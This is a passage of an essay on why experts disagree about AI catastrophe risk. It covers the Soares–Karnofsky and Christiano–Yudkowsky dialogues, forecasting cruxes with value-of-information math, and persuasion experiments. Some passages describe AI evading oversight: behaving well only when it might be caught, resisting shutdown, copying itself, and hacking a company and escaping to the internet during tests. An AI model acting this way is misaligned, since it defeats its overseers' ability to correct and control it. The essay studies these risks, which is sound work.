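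Experts asked for reasons will usually still give some. Kulveit suspects that one mental process reaches the conclusion and another produces a justification for it afterward. In one of his examples, someone feels that a friend wouldn't benefit from a popular productivity system. When asked why, they cite some research they saw on Twitter, and they give in when told that the studies are weak. But the feeling came from having met about a hundred similar people on courses, so they have dropped a possibly sound judgment because of a bad argument that it never depended on. Someone else might refuse to give in, and look stubborn, because their stated reason wasn't the real one either.

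Kulveit recommends saying what an intuition was trained on and how often similar intuitions have been right. This is harder for predictions about superhuman AI, because nobody has a record of such predictions coming true. He compares a newcomer who reads Christiano and Yudkowsky to a Go novice who watches two grandmasters disagree about a position. The novice can't settle the disagreement by having them play each other, because both want the same side to win.

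Specialists may also lack some of each other's training. In September 2021 the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked Yudkowsky about utility functions, which describe how strongly an agent prefers some outcomes to others. Yudkowsky replied that Ngo would need to do homework exercises, but Yudkowsky didn't know how to set them. One might be to work out how to drain money from an agent whose choices seem to break the rules of expected utility, then repeat this a few dozen times with other agents. Yudkowsky thought much of what he knew came from practice with such general patterns, and he despaired of passing it on by argument.

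Ngo asked what the theory had successfully predicted. The question was reasonable, because someone who hasn't done the exercises can't easily tell a deep insight from an unfounded one. But if every important concept takes dozens of exercises to learn, two people can talk for many hours without reaching their real disagreement.

Soares adds that established researchers already agree about most things they can easily test, so their remaining disagreements are the ones that earlier arguments and experiments failed to settle. In a forum discussion of how philosophers argue, one participant similarly suggested that established philosophers may rarely change their minds about their own specialty because they worked through the usual arguments as students.

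### Karnofsky and Soares

In late 2022 Soares commented on a draft by Karnofsky about why AI safety is hard to measure. The comments, which appear in Soares's *Truth and Advantage* (2023), led to a long exchange on the messaging service Slack. Karnofsky then wrote a summary and revised it until both were reasonably happy with it, and it became *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (2023).

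Karnofsky and Soares agreed that a powerful AI would be dangerous if it sought the usual intermediate goals, such as resources and self-preservation, and did not reliably avoid obviously terrible actions. They also agreed that if developers reward AI for ambitious results, they will probably get an AI that avoids terrible actions only when someone might catch it. Karnofsky thought gentler training might produce an AI that was both safe and able to do original research, but Soares saw a deep tension between safety and that ability.

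To find out where they differed, they imagined a language model about 1,000 times the size of GPT-3, with the raw ability to replace today's best alignment researchers. Developers would give it a little more training, perhaps ten rounds, to act exactly as one particular researcher, Alice, would. Both men thought a perfect imitation of Alice would be safe because she is decent. Karnofsky had deliberately chosen a method he considered unusually safe. If it had at least a 20% chance of producing a safe and powerful AI, he would think humanity might get through by luck, but if the chance was 10% or less, he would think humanity needed a breakthrough.

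Soares argued that even this method would probably fail. The AI could predict Alice's routine work from shallow patterns, such as the way she examines one artificial neuron after another. But to predict what she does at the edge of human knowledge, it would have to learn the habits that make her a good researcher, such as stepping back to ask what she is trying to achieve, gathering knowledge that might be useful later and removing obstacles. These habits help with almost any goal, and people show them constantly, so the AI would have plenty of examples to learn from.

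Her decency would be harder to learn. Alice doesn't murder strangers for their money, but someone who secretly planned to take over the world wouldn't either, because that would be a poor way to do it. Her recorded behavior therefore fits many goals, and the AI could predict it well without learning the right one. Original research would take the AI into situations unlike any in its training, where its flawed copy of her decency might fail. Soares was about 85% confident in this argument.

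Karnofsky had two main doubts. He thought an AI might learn fairly easily to avoid egregious acts, and that alignment research might need much less reflection than Soares supposed. He thought an AI could be dumb in many ways and still do excellent research. The second doubt mattered more to him, because without it he would find the first much less plausible.

The exchange stalled when it reached the source of Soares's confidence. Soares described a game in which he names a way the AI could go wrong after training, and his opponent names an example in the training data that would have corrected the fault. He then proposes a subtler fault, and they continue until one of them has to say something far-fetched. Soares had formed his intuitions by, in effect, playing both sides in his head. He admitted that players would find it hard to agree on whose claims were more far-fetched, and he suspected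 that his answer was frustrating.

His answer fits Kulveit's description of an intuition that a person can't fully put into words. It also shows a weakness in the comparison with Go. AlphaGo also improved by playing against itself, but the rules of Go determined who won each game, whereas Soares had to judge the winner himself.

Karnofsky could imagine thinking the problem through in more detail and becoming perhaps 70% confident that Soares was right. But he did not trust that Soares had thought about it as well as Soares believed, and Soares's view conflicted with his own sense of how creative work gets done. He also believed, though he was very unsure, that several machine-learning researchers, including Christiano, had understood the intuition and rejected it.

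The exchange helped Karnofsky understand this line of thought, which he hadn't previously grasped, and he found it much more reasonable than the arguments he had in its place. Yet he wasn't sure his estimate of the overall risk had changed, because he had expected to encounter an argument about this good eventually. That is a sound Bayesian reason not to update, but it also means that a survey of probabilities before and after the exchange might have missed what he learned.

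They then looked for future evidence that would shift their views. Karnofsky proposed that Soares should move toward his view if an AI trained by roughly the methods of the time did useful alignment research while still being silly in many ways, and humanity was still alive. To count, the AI would have to be the main contributor to a paper at least as impressive as the weaker ones on a list of respected alignment papers. Karnofsky would move toward Soares's view if AI was often the lead author of work as interesting as an average paper in *Science* or *Nature* but did nothing comparable in alignment.

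Soares was less hopeful of a clear signal, since other people often admire alignment work that he thinks is hopeless. Karnofsky also worried that both would feel vindicated if he found an AI's papers impressive and Soares did not. They had no comparable test for how easily an AI learns to avoid terrible acts, because Soares expected an AI to fail at this only in extreme situations.

About two years later, a reader reviewed the exchange and thought that neither man had a decisive case and that their main disagreement came down to "a battle of intuitions". Both men had accepted that a faithful copy of a decent person would be safe, but the reader questioned this, arguing that many people would abuse unlimited power. As late as December 2025, an essay that linked to the exchange gave six reasons why the case that alignment is hard seems alien to human intuitions, and vice versa.

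### The dialogues of 2021

From September to November 2021, MIRI's researchers debated in chatrooms with people from other groups, and the institute published the logs almost unedited. Christiano expected AI to transform the economy gradually, with world output doubling over four years before it doubled in one. Yudkowsky thought the economy would probably grow at about its usual rate until an AI suddenly killed everyone.

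Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble even agreeing on terms. Christiano wanted to compare how fast AI systems improve AI with how fast human researchers do. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure such progress and wasn't sure there was a short phrase for the comparison in his own way of thinking. At one point Christiano could not tell whether Yudkowsky had failed to understand him, wasn't trying to, or was being annoying for effect.

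The participants did learn more about each other's views. Christiano's main update was that Yudkowsky thought a little-known company might suddenly build an AI that could end the world, but did not expect one to suddenly build a hugely profitable AI, because he thought regulation and bureaucracy would hold back the profits. This ruled out many of the tests Christiano had in mind, since sudden profits would have been the easiest sign to check. In a separate debate, Ngo became much less sure how much he and Yudkowsky disagreed.

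*Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* (2021), which he wrote after the debate, starts by observing that AI had met several grand challenges with far less general ability than people had expected them to require. According to MIRI's summary, he expected fairly narrow AI to become superhuman at many kinds of scientific research. Karnofsky later held a similar view and Soares denied it, so two separate exchanges led to much the same crux.

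Yudkowsky's account suggests that events had changed his mind more than arguments had. When Ngo asked how much he had shifted in response to Christiano's case for gradual progress, Yudkowsky couldn't remember shifting at all, but said that the deep learning revolution and AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, had changed his views a lot.

Yudkowsky also thought that an earlier debate had made him a worse forecaster. In 2008 he argued with Robin Hanson, who expected AI to advance more slowly and piecemeal, before an audience that seemed to take Hanson very seriously. Yudkowsky concentrated on the strongest reply to Hanson, that AI might rapidly improve itself. He missed the duller possibility that developers would make rapid progress by using far more computing power. People who argue for a long time may get better at answering each other and pay less attention to what neither has thought of.

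### The one bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky also tried to find something to bet on. Yudkowsky suggested several developments that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year or a company spending $10 trillion to train one AI model. Christiano didn't expect those either. He was willing to bet that rapid economic growth would come before the end of the world, but Yudkowsky could hardly win that bet until shortly before the world ended.

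Christiano and Yudkowsky finally found a disagreement about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) records that he put the chance of an AI winning a gold medal by 2025 at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. A gold medal would therefore favor Yudkowsky's view by a likelihood ratio of about 2. If no AI won gold, the result would favor Christiano's view by a ratio of only 92 to 84, or about 1.1. Christiano added that readers could reasonably update less, because neither he nor Yudkowsky had thought about the contest very carefully.

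He expected to learn more about AI from the result than about Yudkowsky. He wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. Each change would at least double the odds. In the 2023 collaboration, eight weeks of argument and news changed the concerned group's median odds by a factor of only 1.33.

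Yudkowsky won his bet with Christiano in July 2025, when OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) quotes OpenAI's announcement that its model had worked under the contestants' rules, in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet access. A reader reported that Christiano had confirmed the outcome.

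Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the result showed little new. Google had already announced in May that one of its models had solved a medium-hard problem from a similar contest, and in July no system solved the "brutal" problem. Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal without the hardest problems would change his view somewhat less.

Christiano had also warned that the bet had little bearing on deep questions about intelligence or on whether AI progress is usually smooth. The two had debated such questions for weeks without finding a more relevant bet. By 2025 one reader had lost track of which underlying views had led them to disagree about the contest.

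Christiano had become much more alarmed by the time he spoke in Toronto in November 2026. AI had advanced a great deal in the meantime, so his change of mind is weak evidence that the conversations persuaded him.

### Who else might be persuaded

There is little evidence for Soares's claim about bystanders. One reader knew several newcomers to the field who had found the dialogues useful for understanding the danger and why people disagree about it. A colleague of Soares's called publishing them one of the most obviously useful things the institute had done. But newcomers can understand a dispute better without being persuaded by either side. Soares's own evidence comes from people who told him they were convinced, and readers unconvinced by his posts had less reason to approach him.

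During the dialogues, Yudkowsky described his lengthy writing for a general audience as a failure. He thought readers kept accepting comforting essays about gradual progress no matter how many he answered, and he had not managed to teach them to spot what he saw as the common error.

Open disagreement can also put outsiders off. A reader of Soares's account thought that machine-learning engineers have little reason to engage with a field whose researchers have argued about basic matters for years and made few distinctive predictions. Another reader replied that such disagreement is normal, because scientists in any field rarely win over their opponents.

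### Whether a better method would help

Soares had tried plain argument, discussion with a facilitator, slow written exchange and live written debate. None of them noticeably sped up agreement. However, he had mostly tried them with people who had long disagreed with him, so his experience is weak evidence about whether they would work on newer disagreements.

Some of his readers favored double crux, a method taught by the Center for Applied Rationality. Two people look for a smaller question on which they also disagree and whose answer would change both their minds about the larger one. One reader asked Soares how many of his hours with Christiano had followed this method, and whether they had taken breaks so that either could change his mind in private without losing face. Soares's account doesn't mention double crux or such breaks. Another reader thought Karnofsky's summary might be the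 best public example of double crux, although it doesn't use the term. If so, the method can identify a disagreement precisely without resolving it. Kulveit argues that it can also identify the wrong disagreement, when the reasons people give are not what convinced them.

Karnofsky and Soares had more success restating each other's views. Soares broadly endorsed Karnofsky's account of his argument, though he would have worded parts of it differently. They probably spent more time on the summary than on the original exchange, and Karnofsky finds that condensing an argument often exposes misunderstandings.

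Ngo also summarized his debates with Yudkowsky, who asked for many careful changes of wording. Yudkowsky complained that Ngo tended to present whatever Yudkowsky had spent the most time arguing about as his central belief, when it was only the point where an earlier opponent had got stuck. A long debate can therefore distort each side's picture of the other, because each hears most about the points it finds hardest to accept.

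Soares facilitated the discussion between Ngo and Yudkowsky. He suggested possible cruxes and helped explain Yudkowsky's view by analogy to a laser that must hit a distant target through fog and mirrors. Such a laser needs ways to refocus and redirect itself, and these would also correct for people's attempts to deflect it. Similarly, a plan robust enough to succeed in a difficult world would tend to overcome human attempts to shut it down. The analogy made the argument clearer, but Soares largely agreed with Yudkowsky, so the discussion did not test neutral facilitation.

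In 2023, Hanson recorded 14 conversations about AI risk with a range of people, after noticing that the two sides tended to talk past each other. His *AI Risk Convo Synthesis* (2023) suggests that opinions differ mainly because some people feel more loyal to humans than to AI, and so expect the worst of AI. He remained unconvinced that disaster was near. A reader offered another explanation, that Hanson thinks of future AI as having its own values, while many of the people he talked to imagine a mindless process with no values. If the reader is right, the conversations did not clear up what kind of AI the two sides were discussing.

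One reader was surprised that Soares had spent so few hours on disagreements that matter so much. He and Christiano spent a hundred hours, or two and a half working weeks, spread over years. Soares now thinks that even weeks together would not bring people like them to agreement, but he does not describe trying that with anyone. Someone pointed out in reply that some of his colleagues had also put in many hours, and that a thousand hours with one person would take a large part of a year that Soares could spend on research.

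Soares's account is also one person's recollection, and others remember such talks differently. Karnofsky came away understanding an important argument better, which Soares's count of failed attempts at agreement doesn't include. In another public exchange, someone defending the research plans of Christiano's group, the Alignment Research Center, complained that the discussion was too vague to explain why the other side thought the problem was hard, but conceded that critics could reasonably make the same complaint about the group's own hopes.

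Kulveit agreed that such conversations soon stop being worth the time, because so much of the disagreement is hard to put into words. He has found it works better for one person to learn as much as possible of both views and then try to match up their concepts and intuitions. He reported some success doing this with the views of Soares's institute and those of Eric Drexler, who expects advanced AI to consist more of many limited services than of one powerful agent. With this approach, two people don't have to explain their intuitions to each other, but whoever does the matching still has to explain the result to both camps.

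## Why events before 2030 are expected to settle little

Two well-informed groups that still disagree after months of argument might at least agree on which events to watch for, and much of the 2023 collaboration went into looking for them. Participants and organizers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and Rosenberg and colleagues turned the most promising into 37 forecasting questions, all but one with a deadline of 2030. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how high they would put the risk from AI if it happened. By these estimates, hardly any of the events would bring the two groups much closer.

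### How to score a crux

Let U be the claim that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and let C be an event that may or may not happen by 2030. Each participant gave three numbers: their credence in U, the probability of C, and the credence they would have in U if C happened. The researchers worked out a fourth, the credence in U if C doesn't happen, from the rule that today's credence must be the weighted average of the possible later ones:

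P(U) = P(C) × P(U | C) + P(not C) × P(U | not C)

Suppose a concerned participant's credence is 25%, and an event with a 20% chance of happening would lower it to 6.2%. If the event doesn't happen, the credence has to rise to 29.7%, because 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%. The increase is small because the participant already thought the event was unlikely.

The value of information (VOI) of a crux is the average size of the change it would cause:

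VOI = P(C) × K(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × K(P(U | not C), P(U))

K(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the gain a forecaster can expect from saying p instead of q if p is the right credence. In the example, with logarithms to base 10, K is 0.054 for the fall to 6.2% and 0.0025 for the rise to 29.7%, so the VOI is about 0.013. Learning for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe would have a VOI of 0.244 for the same person, so the crux is about 5% as informative as that.

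Rosenberg and colleagues chose these figures to illustrate a typical result. Among concerned participants, each person's own best crux was a median of 5.3% as informative as the oracle. The median for skeptics was 9.5%. Someone who puts the risk at 1% would get roughly that much information from an event with a 20% chance of happening, if its happening would raise their estimate to 3.4% and its not happening would lower it to 0.4%.

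### Why a low credence looks stubborn

The averaging rule also limits how far a skeptic can expect to move. Suppose a skeptic's credence is 0.1%, and let x be the chance they give to their credence being 1% or higher by 2030. Their credence can't be below zero in the remaining cases, so the average of their possible later credences is at least x × 1%. That average must equal 0.1%, so x can't be more than 10%. It can be 10% only if their credence would otherwise fall to exactly zero. If it would otherwise fall to 0.05%, x can be at most about 5%.

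The limit is much looser for a concerned person. Someone at 25% can consistently give themselves up to a 76% chance of ending at 1%, because they already think a catastrophe probably won't happen. They can therefore say that events will probably move them to the skeptics' view. A skeptic at 0.1% can give themselves at most a 0.5% chance of reaching the concerned group's 20%, so they would contradict themselves if they said events would probably move them there. The concerned person will sound open-minded and the skeptic dogmatic, even if both are following the same rule.

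One skeptic noticed this kind of contradiction in their own forecast. On a call, they had guessed there was perhaps a 50% chance that the next seven years would change their estimate, almost certainly upward. "Maybe that means my forecast is too low," they concluded, and multiplied it by ten, from 0.000001% to 0.00001%.

Although people can expect events before 2030 to settle little, they should still change their minds if something surprising happens. The median skeptic would have raised their risk estimate from 0.1% to 1% if independent testers found that AI had certain dangerous abilities, but gave this finding only a 1% chance. It would be fair to call skeptics stubborn if they stayed at 0.1% after such a finding. Rosenberg and colleagues also recalculated the skeptics' value of information using the concerned group's probabilities for each event, and the median value for this finding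 became about 120 times larger. So if the concerned group is right about what is coming, the skeptics will learn far more than they expect to.

### What each side was waiting for

The table shows the groups' median answers on six of the questions, for comparison with their starting medians of 25% and 0.1%.

| Event by 2030 | Chance (concerned) | Chance (skeptics) | Credence in catastrophe if it happens (concerned) | Credence in catastrophe if it happens (skeptics) |
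|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade deactivation | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.2% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
| Top superforecasters are at least 90% sure that technology able to cause human extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% | 20% | 25% | 0.75% |
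| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |

The two groups were mostly waiting for different things. Apart from war, the concerned group's best cruxes were about alignment: what researchers in the field think, whether someone finds a solution in principle, and whether AI shows dangerous abilities. The skeptics wanted to know whether anyone would build something capable of killing everyone, and whether AI would seek power outside a thought experiment, for example by swinging an election on its own initiative.

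For both groups, the most informative question with a 2030 deadline was whether people they already trusted would change their minds. These people included five alignment researchers, among them Christiano, Soares and Ngo, whose long conversations had produced little agreement. The question helps members of each group predict their own opinions, but it doesn't identify what would change the minds of the people they trust. If those people are also waiting for one another, nobody has identified the event that would change their minds.

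Six questions had no value for the median participant on either side. They included whether the US economy would grow by at least 4% a year, and whether AI would write review articles and best-selling apps by itself. People often discuss such milestones as if they would settle disagreements about AI risk.

### The best shared crux

To find events that might bring people together, Rosenberg and colleagues also calculated a value of discrimination (VOD). They define the disagreement between two people with credences a and b as K(a, b) + K(b, a), which simplifies to

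D = (a − b) × log(odds of a / odds of b)

This is the gap in probability multiplied by the logarithm of the ratio between the two people's odds. The VOD is the amount by which they can expect D to shrink:

VOD = D now − [P(C) × D if C happens + P(not C) × D if it doesn't]

The two people may disagree about the probability of C, so the formula uses the geometric mean of their odds as a compromise. A negative VOD means they should expect to end up further apart.

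The best shared crux was whether METR, a group that tests advanced AI for catastrophic risks, or a similar project would find three dangerous autonomous abilities in AI, all of them in the real world or a close simulation of it. This question was expected to reduce disagreement the most for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant. No other question ranked first for more than seven pairs.

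In the median pair, Blake, a skeptic, put the risk at 0.2%, and Yael, a concerned participant, put it at 22.9%. Yael would rise to 30.5% if testers found the abilities, widening the gap to about 30 points, and fall to 19.4% if they didn't, narrowing it to about 19. Blake would hardly move in either case. The compromise probability of the finding was 22%, so the expected disagreement falls by 5.35%, which Rosenberg and colleagues express as a narrowing from 22.7 points to 21.5. Weighting the two possible gaps by their probabilities gives 21.7, so the expected narrowing is one point or slightly more.

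The two would not meet in the middle. They would get closer only if nothing alarming turned up and Yael relaxed.

Even this small gain depends on them disagreeing about how likely the finding is. If both gave it the same probability, their credences would, on average, stay the same, so neither could expect the gap to shrink. A good shared crux must therefore be an event the two sides forecast differently. This is a problem for the AI debate, because experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament often agreed about the near future while disagreeing about extinction.

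Some events would probably widen the gap. For the question about the five alignment researchers, the median pair was Riley, a concerned participant who put the risk at 30%, and Claire, a skeptic who put it at 0.0000001%. Riley's estimate would fall to 15% if the researchers halved theirs and rise to about 34% if they didn't, while Claire's wouldn't change either way. Since both thought the researchers probably wouldn't halve their estimates, they should expect to end up about 33 points apart instead of 30.

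These scores are rough because most rest on ten-minute forecasts and the groups were small. When the researchers repeatedly drew new groups of eleven from the same participants, the concerned group's top questions stayed near the top, but much of the skeptics' ranking turned out to be noise. One question, about a scenario in which AI had caused two disasters, the second larger than the first, appeared in both a ten-minute and an hour-long version. The concerned group's median credence after such disasters was 37% in the ten-minute version and 17% in the hour-long one.

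The project also scored each event separately. Several surprises together might be more informative than any single one, though the information they provide would probably overlap. The forecast runs to 2100, so 2030 is early. For the concerned group, the most informative question was about explosive economic growth and had a deadline of 2070.

### What the first results showed

By mid-2025, 38 of the 2022 tournament's questions had answers, and the domain experts had clearly forecast AI progress better than the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to AI reaching the gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. The experts had therefore given the actual result 3.7 times the probability that superforecasters had. On three other AI benchmarks,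 covering mathematics, general knowledge and reading, the ratio was between 2 and 3.5.

The experts had no such lead on climate technology. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million, and the experts' was 0.60 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did worse than a simple forecast of no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly.

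There were only four AI questions, all about what AI can do, though a concerned reader could reasonably say that they matter more here than the price of hydrogen. Short-run accuracy in the tournament was also unrelated to views on long-term risk. More answers will come in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance, and domain experts 9%.

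### Which cruxes 2026 has settled

The question about famous mathematical problems has almost certainly been answered. It covered the Collatz conjecture and the unsolved problems on two lists, David Hilbert's of 1900 and the Millennium Prize problems. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is on both lists. The proof was found with the company's AI, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. In 2025 the median expert surveyed by Murphy and colleagues gave only a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040.

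The skeptics of 2023 thought such a result twice as likely as the concerned group did. Neither group expected it to change their estimates of the risk much, which made it nearly useless as a crux. The median skeptic would have put the risk at 0.12% after an AI solution and 0.10% without one. The concerned group's median would have been 20% after a solution and about 24% without one, so a solution might have reassured them slightly.

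Another question asked whether AI would forecast more accurately than a team of ten superforecasters in 2030. AI is already close. In September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The skeptics had put the chance of a yes on this question at 19%, and a yes would take their median only to 0.2%.

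AI forecasters may also help less with cruxes than with ordinary questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* notes that when the institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one thing is if another happens. Experts thought the AI systems were still behind the best superforecasters on such questions.

Events in the summer of 2026 came closer to meeting the best shared crux. In late July OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, without the researchers' knowledge. OpenAI and METR later described how hundreds of AI agents had coordinated to get onto the open internet, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. This is alarming, but the crux requires a finding that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade deactivation, and getting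 onto the internet doesn't establish all three. The hack would count as power-seeking under one of the skeptics' best cruxes only if the developer then tried to disable or destroy the system.

Real events often fall outside a forecasting question's wording. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panelists gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The institute did not count the suspension because Anthropic had already released the models.

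### Whether the skeptics have moved

The best evidence on changes of opinion comes from asking the same people twice. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers 264 experts and superforecasters who predicted, in mid-2025 and again in April and May 2026, how important AI would be by 2040. They used a ten-level scale on which level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity.

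| | Average in 2025 | Average in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |

Superforecasters, the group that supplied nine of the eleven skeptics in 2023, moved about twice as far as the experts. They have also caught up with the experts on how soon they expect AGI. If it arrives this century, their median date was 2047, compared with 2050 for the experts. But across both groups, 74% of people stayed within one level of their earlier answer, and 11% moved down by more than one.

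Superforecasters believed that AI would be more powerful, but most were still optimistic about it. In the same survey, 70% expected its effect on the US over the next 20 years to be somewhat or very positive, compared with 58% of experts. In the next survey, they gave a median 70% chance of a major AI-driven harm event by 2050, slightly above the experts' 62%. Because the two groups think such an event about equally likely, they can't expect it to bring their views on extinction closer together.

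Both surveys covered a wider group than the skeptics of 2023 and closed before the Hugging Face disclosure and the Riemann proof. They are good evidence that superforecasters now take AI's power more seriously, but they can't show how events in the second half of 2026 affected anyone's view of the danger.

Surveys of AI researchers show a modest rise in concern. The fourth AI Impacts survey was taken in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the survey's median estimate of the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment as 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. The mean rose only from about 16% to 18%. Respondents tend to pick round numbers, so a small shift among people in the middle can double the median. Only 10% of those invited replied, and they weren't necessarily the same people who answered the earlier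 survey.

A more recent survey found that more than half of AI researchers favor slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems, as Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*. But that is a view about policy, and even someone who sees a 1% chance of catastrophe can hold it.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), two prominent doubters, consider today's estimates of existential risk from AI no more rigorous than earlier ones. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they republished their 2024 essay because such probabilities had become so influential. They object that no validated method produces these numbers, so higher estimates don't answer their objection. Narayanan does not oppose forecasting in general, and he advises the institute's expert panel.

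Waiting won't test the long-range forecasts either. Tetlock's usual remedy for vague predictions is to define the outcome, set a deadline and see what happens. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, calls this "not wholly satisfactory" when the prediction is human extinction. Tetlock and the institute now also have AI systems forecast smaller disasters, starting at a thousand deaths. People can observe these disasters, which may be a guide to the larger risk.

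### People whom events did change

Events have changed the minds of some well-informed people. Hinton resigned from Google in 2023, citing his age but also warning that AI was becoming more dangerous. Bengio changed his mind in the months after ChatGPT came out. According to the International Business Times, he has since explained that researchers had expected AI to take "decades or centuries", when it might take only a few years.

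A chatbot moved Bengio a long way, yet progress in AI was a weak crux for the skeptics of 2023. One likely reason is that people can have low risk estimates for different reasons. Someone who thinks superhuman AI would bring a 20% risk of catastrophe, but sees only a 5% chance of anyone building it this century, puts the overall risk at 1%. If a new system raises the 5% to 80%, the overall risk rises to 16%. The median skeptic in 2023 already gave a 90% chance to very capable AI by 2100, so becoming certain of it would raise a risk of 0.1% only to 0.11%, although an earlier arrival would also leave more years for something to go wrong. Progress alone can convert people who thought AI was dangerous but far away, but it does little to change the minds of those who expect powerful AI and think the world will cope.

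People who change their minds in public also attract more attention than people who don't. LeCun saw the same chatbots as Hinton and Bengio, but a list published in 2025 still put his estimate of AI risk below 0.01%.

A famous convert can influence others. One skeptic in the 2023 collaboration raised their forecast from 0.1% to 0.2%, partly because they got a better sense of how much risk Hinton and other developers saw. Another doubled their forecast simply because most other participants had given higher ones. Measured in odds, each skeptic moved further than the concerned group's median did over the whole project.

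In 2026 the most visible shift was among people who were already worried. In September Christiano said he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. He is one of the five researchers in the concerned group's best crux. Unless he changes his view, three of the other four would have to halve their estimates by 2030 for that question to resolve positively. If they don't, people like Riley will become more worried and people like Claire will not change their level of concern.

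## What conversation and physical presence add to an argument

The skeptics and the concerned participants of 2023 argued mostly in writing and never met, and events before 2030 will probably not settle their disagreement. Meeting in person can add exchange, fit and presence to an argument. Exchange means that the speaker answers objections as they arise. Fit means that the speaker can choose arguments for this particular listener. Presence covers the speaker's voice and face, the trust they may inspire, and the listener's undivided attention. Researchers can partly separate the effects of exchange and presence by studying email correspondence, which has exchange without presence, and recorded lectures, which have a voice and a face without exchange.

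### What each could do to an entangled belief

Conversation should help most when a person's assumptions support one another. In the shutdown test example, persuading the skeptical reader on only one point had little effect. A speaker can hear which assumption the listener relies on next and respond to it, while an essayist has to guess this in advance for each reader.

In conversation, a speaker can save time by fitting the argument to the listener. If several of the listener's doubts depend on AI improving gradually, as Yann LeCun's seem to, the speaker can go straight to that question. The speaker can also cite people the listener trusts. The skeptics of 2023, for example, trusted superforecasters more than alignment researchers.

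Meeting in person could change people's views by building trust. The skeptic in an earlier example, whose credence was 0.12%, saw only a 0.6% chance that the concerned experts were reasoning well. If dinner with one of those experts raises that chance to 5%, the skeptic's credence should rise to about 1%, even if neither of them offers a new argument. People also pay more attention in person, because a conversation is harder to skim than a comment thread.

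### Asking in person and by email

People are far more willing to do a small favor for a stranger who asks face to face than for one who emails. In *Ask in Person*, Roghanizad and Bohns (2016) had 45 students each ask ten strangers to fill out a personality questionnaire. Some asked in person around campus and others by email, using nearly the same script. On average, 7.15 of the ten strangers agreed in person and 0.21 agreed by email. The students had expected between five and six to agree either way.

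In a second experiment, strangers who had already agreed to fill out a questionnaire for a dollar were asked to correct the grammar in a document for free. On average, 5.43 out of seven agreed in person and 2.43 by email. Those asked in person trusted the requester more and felt more empathy, but also found it more uncomfortable to refuse. The email figure is shaky because only 44 of the 210 people emailed completed the paid questionnaire, and the researchers filled out the sample by drawing repeatedly from those 44.

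In a 2022 follow-up, Roghanizad and Bohns compared more channels. According to Toronto Metropolitan University, asking face to face again worked better than any alternative, and people who needed help underestimated both this advantage and the advantage of richer channels over email.

Voting experiments show something similar. In 2000 Alan Gerber and Donald Green compared phone calls with doorstep visits that gave people the same information about an election. Only the visits raised turnout, according to a summary by J-PAL, a research center that promotes randomized trials. Gerber and Green could only speculate that a visit may make the information more memorable or the request seem more urgent.

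A visit may also be evidence in itself. *What Persuades Voters?* describes a field experiment in a 2010 local election, in which personal contact with the candidate won votes. The visits seem to have worked as a costly signal of the candidate's quality, and social pressure does not seem to explain the result. An AI researcher who crosses a country to warn one skeptic similarly shows sincerity, but the trip is weak evidence of danger because a sincere person on the other side could make it too.

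People can fill out a questionnaire or vote without changing a belief, so these experiments are better evidence about whether people will listen to an argument than about whether they will accept it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps: a person has to receive a message before they can accept it. Physical presence clearly helps with the first step.

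### Hearing an opponent instead of reading one

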